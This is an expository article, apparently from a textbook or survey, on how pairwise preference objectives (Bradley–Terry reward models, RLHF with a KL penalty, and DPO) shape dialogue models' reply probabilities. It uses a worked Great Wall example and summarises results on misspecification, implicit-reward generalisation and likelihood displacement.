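# Pairwise preference objectives for dialogue responses and what the preferences encode

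## Preference pairs, reward models and response probabilities

Preference training is one of the later stages in making a conversational language model. The developer starts from a model that can already answer questions and collects pairs of replies to the same message. A person or another model marks the better reply in each pair, and the developer trains on those marks to make replies like the better ones more common. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT.

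A pairwise preference label records only that one reply was preferred to another, not by how much or why. The preferred reply may have been more accurate, or just longer or more polite. The two questions to answer are therefore how training on these labels changes the probabilities of different replies, and which properties of replies the labels reflect.

One made-up case will keep the machinery concrete. A user writes: "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so I'll open my talk with that. Write the line." The claim is a popular myth. Suppose the model has only three possible replies, with these invented probabilities:

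| Reply | What it does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon and offers another opening | 0.30 |
| Agreement | Writes the line as requested | 0.20 |
| Question | Asks whether the talk needs a true fact or is setting up a myth to knock down | 0.50 |

### The probability of a whole reply

A language model doesn't store a list of replies with a number beside each one. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a dialogue $x$ is the product of those steps:

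$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, including the marker that ends it, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over replies, which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. If the correction were only three tokens long, with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30.

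Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and the product shrinks fast. A reply of 200 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The natural logarithm of that number is a manageable −138.6. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term, and they turn ratios into differences. In the example, log 0.30 − log 0.20 = 0.405, which is another way of writing that the correction is 1.5 times as probable as the agreement. (It follows that no single real reply to the Great Wall message would have a probability anywhere near 0.30. Think of the three as families of similar replies.)

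The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. If training raises the probability of the correction from 0.30 to 0.40, the agreement and the question must lose a combined 0.10. A preference for the correction over the agreement doesn't determine how that loss is divided between them.

### Where the pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A model already trained to imitate good example answers samples two replies to a prompt, and a human labeler picks the one they like better. The resulting preference pair consists of a dialogue context $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). In the running example, the labeler sees the correction and the agreement, and picks the correction. The question, which the model would produce half of the time, is not in the pair.

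Practice is messier. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labelers between four and nine replies at once, asked for a ranking, and split each ranking into all of its pairs. That yields 6 pairs from four replies and 36 from nine. Other projects collect graded judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, which the developers then cut down to a single binary label before training. A landslide and a coin-flip look the same after that step. (Some methods do keep ties, or work from unpaired thumbs-up marks.)

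Many preference pairs do not depend on human taste. In mathematics, a developer can use a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Lambert gives an example for precise instructions, a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without it, then uses the compliant poem as the chosen response. Developers also use language models to judge responses. The usual recipe for UltraFeedback, an early and influential dataset built from AI feedback, pairs the highest-rated of several replies to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

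A single preference label can cover several differences between two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on replies from many models. The user asks who the South African president is. The rejected reply, from Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The chosen reply, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The chosen reply is more up to date, but it is also much longer, uses full sentences, and hedges. The label would be the same whether the annotator wanted only the right name or the caveat as well, and another annotator might have had different reasons or made a different choice.

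### Turning comparisons into scores

To learn from such pairs, most methods assume a rule that links hidden quality to observed choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If we write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, the rule becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_i - r_j, \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

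Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

If the correction has a score of 2 and the agreement has a score of 1, the probability that the correction is preferred is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$ = 7.389/10.107 = 0.731.

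A reward model is a separate network that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which would normally predict the next token, with one that outputs a single number for the whole reply. They then train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

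With scores of 2 and 1, the loss on the Great Wall pair is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeler had picked the agreement, the same scores would give a loss of −log 0.269 = 1.313. The loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal and 0.049 when the preferred response scores 3 higher. It keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training on a pair with a single label always favors a wider gap. Conflicting labels limit the gap. If 73.1% of labelers chose the correction and the rest chose the agreement, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.

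Adding 5 to both scores gives the correction 7 and the agreement 6, but the gap is still 1, so the win probability is still 0.731 and the loss is unchanged. Pairwise data therefore can't distinguish the two sets of scores. Ouyang and colleagues used this fact to shift all the scores so that the answers their labelers had written themselves averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores without changing the predicted preferences. Bradley–Terry training thus determines only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. If a reply about the Great Wall scores 7 and another about tax law scores 2, we can't conclude from the scores alone that the first is a better answer to its question.

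The same arithmetic limits what a reward model can learn from a pair about the properties of replies. Liu and colleagues work through the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of features. The loss then depends only on how the features differ between the two replies, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on those differences. A feature with the same value in both replies cancels, so if the correction and the agreement are equally long and equally polite, the pair gives no information about length or politeness. In the South African pair, the right name, the extra length and the caveat all appear in the same reply, so the regression cannot tell from that pair alone how much each contributed to the preference. It needs other pairs in which these features vary separately, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. If the dataset has few of those, the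 reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or caveats when the annotators were choosing for accuracy.

Reward models fit human choices moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. Both figures are close to the rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another, about 73%.

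### Training the policy against the scores

In the second stage of RLHF the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL term, like the reward, is averaged over prompts. The first part is the average score of the replies that the policy generates. In the second part, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: the average, over replies drawn from the policy, of the log of each reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The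 number β sets the price of moving, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

The Great Wall example is small enough to compute. Treat its three probabilities as the reference model. The correction scores 2 and the agreement 1. The reward model will put a number on the question as well, though no labeler ever compared it with anything; say 1.5. Here are three candidate policies, with probabilities in the order correction, agreement, question:

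| Policy | Average reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Modest shift (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | 1.70 | 0.097 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Always correct (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.204 | 0.80 | 1.88 |

At β = 1, the modest shift scores highest of the three. At β = 0.1, the penalty for drifting is small, so a policy that always gives the correction scores highest. Adding 5 to every score would raise every entry in the last two columns by 5 without changing the ranking, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter here.

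The reward model already scores the correction highest, but Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for still keeping the policy close to the reference model. First, the reward model learned from replies that resemble the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from them. Second, the penalty keeps some variety in the output, where pure reward maximisation would collapse onto a single top-scoring answer for each prompt. The first problem affects the example, because the question's score of 1.5 is an extrapolated guess. If it had been 4, a policy with a small β would have switched almost entirely to asking questions, with no human judgment to support the change.

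Developers can't optimise this objective by simple gradient descent through the generated text, because picking a token is a discrete step. They use reinforcement learning algorithms instead, most famously proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy in small steps towards the better-scoring ones. This takes a lot of memory, because four models have to be loaded at once (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

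### From paired comparisons to chatbots

The statistical core of these objectives is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Human judges watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the agent trained on the predicted rewards. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula.

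Researchers began training language models this way in 2019, at first on narrow tasks such as summarisation. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general use with InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and found that labelers preferred the replies of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, was trained in nearly the same way.

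In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places preference training between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. This newer kind now takes a growing share of the computing budget. He reports that in academic comparisons AI judges can label pairs about as usefully as people, but that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

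## How direct preference optimization differs from a reward-model loss

The policy that RLHF searches for by reinforcement learning has a simple formula. DPO uses this formula to train the policy without reinforcement learning. Its loss has the same form as a reward model's loss but is applied to a different kind of score.

### The best policy for a given set of scores

For one prompt, the RLHF objective is

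$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now build a new distribution. Take each reply's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

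With this definition, a little algebra turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so only the KL term affects which policy is best. That term reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

Here is the Great Wall example at β = 1:

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | Probability × e^score | Best policy |
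|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.30 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.443 |
| Agreement | 0.20 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.109 |
| Question | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.241 | 0.448 |

The fourth column sums to $Z$ ≈ 5.00. The objective reaches log 5.00 = 1.61, just above the 1.60 of the modest shift in the earlier table. At β = 0.1, the same scores would give the correction a probability of 0.989, the question 0.011, and the agreement almost zero.

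With three replies, $Z$ is easy to compute. For a real model, $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could produce, which nobody can compute exactly. The formula was known before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use.

### How the normalising term cancels

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

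The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, so it cancels. In the example, the log-ratios are 0.390 for the correction and −0.610 for the agreement. They differ by exactly 1, as the original scores did, so the predicted probability that the correction is preferred is still 0.731.

The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, where θ is the model's parameters. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

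$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. DPO assigns each reply a score called the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. This score is positive if the reply has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable.

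To compute the loss, a developer runs the policy and the frozen reference model over both replies, without generating any text, and adds up each reply's token log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen reply totals −140 under the reference model and −135 under the policy, and the rejected reply totals −120 and −126. The log-ratios are +5 and −6, so the margin is 11. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(1.1) = 0.287.

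In this example, the model gives the rejected reply a higher log-probability (−126) than the preferred one (−135). The pair still counts as correctly ranked under DPO, because DPO scores each reply by how much its log-probability has changed relative to the reference model, not by the log-probability itself.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

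Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is the pair's weight. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. With β = 0.1, a pair at margin −20 has weight 0.88, the pair in the example above has 0.25, and a pair at margin 30 has 0.05. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly and very little to pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

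The weight matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it, the language model could degenerate.

### The same curve with different scores

The DPO loss and the reward-model loss differ in where their scores come from. Both are −log σ of a score gap, and their gradients have the same weight, except that the reward model's weight uses its own score gap in place of βm.

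A reward model's last layer can output any number. It can raise the score of the correction by 1 and leave the other replies alone. Implicit rewards don't have that freedom, because they are built from probabilities. Multiplying a reply's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ gives back its probability under the policy, so

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

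The implicit rewards for a prompt therefore can't all be positive. In the example, they are 0.390, −0.610 and −0.110. Raising one means lowering at least one other.

This constraint alone doesn't stop DPO from matching a reward model. Only score differences matter, so we can always add the same constant to every score for a prompt to make the sum meet the constraint. For the scores 2, 1 and 1.5, that constant is −1.610. Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences, provided that the policy can take any probabilities.

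DPO changes the policy from the first step, while training a reward model leaves the policy unchanged until the reinforcement learning stage. About half of the first samples in that stage will be questions, so the reward model's estimate of the question's score affects the result. DPO uses only the fixed pairs, so if none of them contains the question, its probability changes only as a side effect of changes in the probabilities of the other two responses.

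### When the two routes reach the same policy

DPO follows algebraically from the RLHF objective, so the two procedures reach the same policy under certain assumptions. The annotators' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy must be able to represent whatever probabilities the formula requires, and the pairs must cover the replies the model might give. The argument also assumes plenty of data, a reward model that can represent the true scores, and training that finds the optimum at each stage.

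The Bradley–Terry premise can fail even when every annotator is consistent. For example, a third of annotators might rank the correction first, then the agreement, then the question. Another third might rank them agreement, question, correction, and the rest question, correction, agreement. Two-thirds would then favour the correction over the agreement, two-thirds the agreement over the question, and two-thirds the question over the correction. No set of scores can represent this cycle. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same score, so training leaves the policy unchanged even though every comparison had a clear majority. RLHF and DPO both fail in this way because both use the logistic rule. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) concede that the rule is not a reasonable assumption for labels pooled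 across raters, which is how developers collect them at scale.

When the preference pairs cover the responses poorly, more than one policy can minimize DPO's loss. Suppose every pair compares the correction with the agreement, and 73.1% of the labels favour the correction. At β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the correction is 4.08 times as probable as the agreement. This holds if the correction, agreement and question have probabilities of 0.443, 0.109 and 0.448. It also holds if they have probabilities of 0.100, 0.025 and 0.875, which makes the correction rarer than before training. A reward model can likewise score the question at 1.5 or 3.66 without changing its loss, and those scores lead to the first and second policies respectively.

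Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scores, RLHF and DPO share the same set of best solutions under idealised assumptions, whatever the data coverage. But training may still reach different solutions in that set. In RLHF, the reward model's extrapolated score for questions takes effect as soon as the policy generates them, and the KL penalty applies to those samples too. DPO computes neither a score nor a penalty for them. Song and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which the implicit reward is close to the true one but the policy behind it is far from the reference model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) say in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce such a policy.

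### A policy that cannot set every probability

Recent theoretical work has challenged the premise of a flexible policy more than any other premise. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible replies, so making one reply more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

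Gopalan and colleagues show that, in that situation, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, among the rewards the policy can express. More frequent kinds of pair count for more in this fit. The closest fit can still be a bad policy. Their example, applied here to the Great Wall, has three replies and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The correction has a true score of 2, the question 1 and the agreement 0. The question's score is different here to fit their setup. All three replies start out equally probable. Raising θ makes the question more probable and the correction less probable.

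Most of the pairs compare the question with the agreement. The question usually wins, so DPO raises θ to fit those labels, and the correction, the best reply of all, loses probability. Working this through at β = 1, in the extreme where these pairs swamp the rest, gives:

| | True score | Before training | After DPO | After RL on the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
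| Question | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Agreement | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average score | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than before training. Reinforcement learning moves θ in the opposite direction because it maximizes the average score of the policy's outputs, which rises when the correction replaces the question.

With equal numbers of all three kinds of comparison, DPO also moves θ in the right direction. It moves θ in the wrong direction only when question–agreement pairs outnumber each of the other kinds by more than about 3.65 to 1. A developer who reuses a public dataset may not know its ratio, or what the ratio would need to be.

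The example shows that good coverage is not enough for DPO to succeed. Its starting policy covers every reply equally, its labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. However, its model has only one parameter, far fewer than real models have, and the paper's general analysis holds only for a large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

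Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, AuxDPO. It gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number, which the loss adds to the implicit reward. A penalty restricts these numbers to directions that, near the reference model, wouldn't change the policy that reinforcement learning would choose. In effect, AuxDPO restores some of the freedom that a reward model has. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The original model got 25.4% right, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. This large gain doesn't prove that misspecification held DPO back, since the extra numbers might help for other reasons.

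### Which route does better

A reward model can also be too limited, and RLHF then performs worse. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses all four combinations of adequate or too-limited reward models and policies, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It scores each final policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

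| | Policy flexible enough | Policy too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model flexible enough | Same result | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward model too limited | DPO at least as good, sometimes better | Depends on the case |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy that the model can express, and DPO may miss it for the reason in the example above. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the policy against flawed scores that DPO never uses. Shi and colleagues also studied online DPO, which keeps collecting labels on new pairs sampled from the current policy. It didn't close the gap with RLHF when only the policy was limited, but it could beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy shared the same limits.

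They tested the pattern with GPT-2-large, a small model by today's standards, and used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, RLHF outperformed online DPO. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better.

Results on larger models are mixed. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The DPO summaries won about 61% of the time and the PPO summaries 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. Later comparisons have mostly favoured the two-stage method, and Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source examples. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO won early comparisons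 because the PPO runs used a weak reward model. This can't fully explain the early results, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward in one of the early tasks, writing positive film reviews.

### Why a detour through a reward model might help

If the two-stage route is better than DPO, it is unclear why, because the reward model's information about preferences all comes from the same pairs that DPO uses. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information but can't add any, and samples from the policy contain no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations, including better regularisation towards the reference model and the chance to train a reward model on a wider range of data, but find evidence against each as a full account.

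They favour the explanation that judging is often easier than producing. For example, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. If a simple rule is enough to tell good replies from bad, a modest number of pairs may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning can then limit its search to policies that do well under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search through all policies. This could apply even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture and size. They say only that, of the hypotheses they tested, this one had the least evidence against it.

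Shi and colleagues make a related point mathematically, that a simple rule about whole replies can become a complicated rule about single tokens. A reward model scores the finished reply, while a policy picks one token at a time. To make the correction more common, training has to raise the probability of an opening such as "Actually" by an amount that depends on everything the reference model might write after that word.

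They prove that this can make DPO need more data. When the true score depends on only k of d features, in a task with two-token replies, a reward model trained on n pairs can reach a squared error of order (k log d)/n, while DPO's error stays at order d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 14 times as large. The proof favors the reward model by giving it an estimator designed for this kind of sparse score. But in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, where both methods used ordinary training, the explicit reward model again had the advantage as the data shrank.

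### Testing the implicit reward as a ranker

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of reward without reinforcement learning. They train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, then count how often each gives the chosen response the higher score on new pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran an early systematic comparison of DPO's implicit reward model with an explicit reward model, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two performed about equally, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs.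 Across five such settings, the implicit reward model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with DPO and then for two more rounds, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label new replies. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate after DPO was 10.1%. The extra rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

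Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison in a way that separates different kinds of change. They trained both types of reward on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on UltraFeedback chat data and once on a mathematics dataset. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
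|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 97.2% to near chance on mathematics pairs from a different benchmark. When the subject changed, it did no worse than the explicit reward, and after training on chat it was ten points better. The earlier finding that implicit rewards do worse on unfamiliar data is therefore too broad. The results for held-out chat also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found a tie.

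Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, the list of numbers in which the network summarises the prompt and reply. If the representations stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of some new reply in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\mathrm{new}},\; h_{\mathrm{chosen}} - h_{\mathrm{rejected}} \rangle$$

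where $h$ is the representation of each prompt and reply, and the angle brackets measure how well two representations line up. The wording matters only through $h$. Replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen reply gains as well.

For an implicit reward, the change in a reply's reward also depends on whether its tokens match those in the training pair. Suppose every reply is one token long, and training favours "Yes" over "No". If only the output layer changes, the step raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves those of "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" shift only because all the probabilities must add up to one, which changes both by the same factor. However long this training continues, it never gives "Sure" a higher implicit reward than "Nope".

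With longer replies, the effect can even reverse. Where the new reply has a different token from the chosen one in a similar context, the update can lower the new reply's reward. Razin and colleagues saw this in a controlled experiment, in which they wrote four replies agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained models to favour agreement. Both types of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked agreement above disagreement every time, while the implicit reward did so only about 2% of the time.

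They also tested the idea that implicit rewards rank badly because the same network has to learn to write good replies. They trained models to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each one once and returns to the start, because such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new examples, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, yet the same model never produced a correct route. This is possible because, at β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means a reply has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more probable. If its probability began at 10⁻²⁰, the model will still practically never write it.

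This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about trained policies. The difficulty of writing good replies may still help explain why DPO policies fall behind, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank replies less accurately.

Razin and colleagues ruled out two further explanations by changing one feature at a time. The first was that an implicit reward uses the representations of unfinished replies, which might be misleading, but explicit reward models that also used them kept their advantage. The second was that an implicit reward depends on a reference model, but removing that model did not close the gap. Their experiments do not explain why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code after training on chat.

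## Why a preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss on a pair falls whenever the margin grows, even if the chosen response becomes less probable. Such a drop in probability is common in practice, and in the worst cases it has moved models towards the opposite of the labelled preference.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

Take the Great Wall pair again, with the correction as the chosen response, the agreement as the rejected one, and β = 1. Training might produce either of these policies:

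| | Correction | Agreement | Question | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Correction doubles | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Correction halves | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 2.303 | 0.095 |

If the correction's probability doubles and the agreement's falls to a fifth of its starting value, the margin is log 2 − log 0.2 = log 10. If the correction's probability halves and the agreement's falls to a twentieth, the margin is log 0.5 − log 0.05, which is also log 10. In both cases the correction ends up 15 times as probable as the agreement, up from 1.5 times. Any probability the pair loses goes to the question, which has no term in the loss.

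A developer who watches only the loss or the share of pairs ranked correctly can't tell these policies apart. Their KL divergences from the reference model, 0.23 and 0.30, don't help much either.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call what happens in the last row likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. If both fall for a single pair, the rejected response's log-probability must fall even more, and responses outside the pair must become more likely.

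*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a clear record of one such run. It trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average log-probabilities were:

| Passes over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
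| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand passes is far more than anyone would use in practice, but chosen responses also become less likely in more ordinary runs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that DPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses on test pairs the model had not trained on.

### Shared parameters and overlapping gradients

Displacement would be impossible if the model had a separate score for each reply that training could adjust independently. DPO would raise the correction's score, lower the agreement's by the same amount, and leave the question's unchanged. The correction's probability would rise at every step, and at a margin of log 10 the probabilities would be 0.63 for the correction, 0.04 for the agreement and 0.33 for the question. In a real model the replies share parameters, so an update that lowers the agreement's probability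 also changes the correction's.

For one small training step on one pair, the effect is easy to write down. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise the chosen and the rejected response fastest. Then

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

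*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) each derive a version of this. The change in the chosen response's log-probability is $\|g_w\|^2$ minus the overlap between the two gradients, $g_w \cdot g_l$. For example, in a model with only two parameters, let $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The overlap is 2, so the chosen response changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one by 2 − 5 = −3. Both become less likely, but the margin between them grows by 2.

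The overlap can exceed $\|g_w\|^2$ only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, which tends to happen when it has more tokens or when the model assigns its tokens lower probability. Similarity alone isn't enough, because if the two gradients were equal, the step would change nothing. When the chosen response has the longer gradient, a small enough step on that pair always makes the chosen response more likely.

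The balance can also change during training. When Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, as the effect of the overlap became larger than the response's own upward push.

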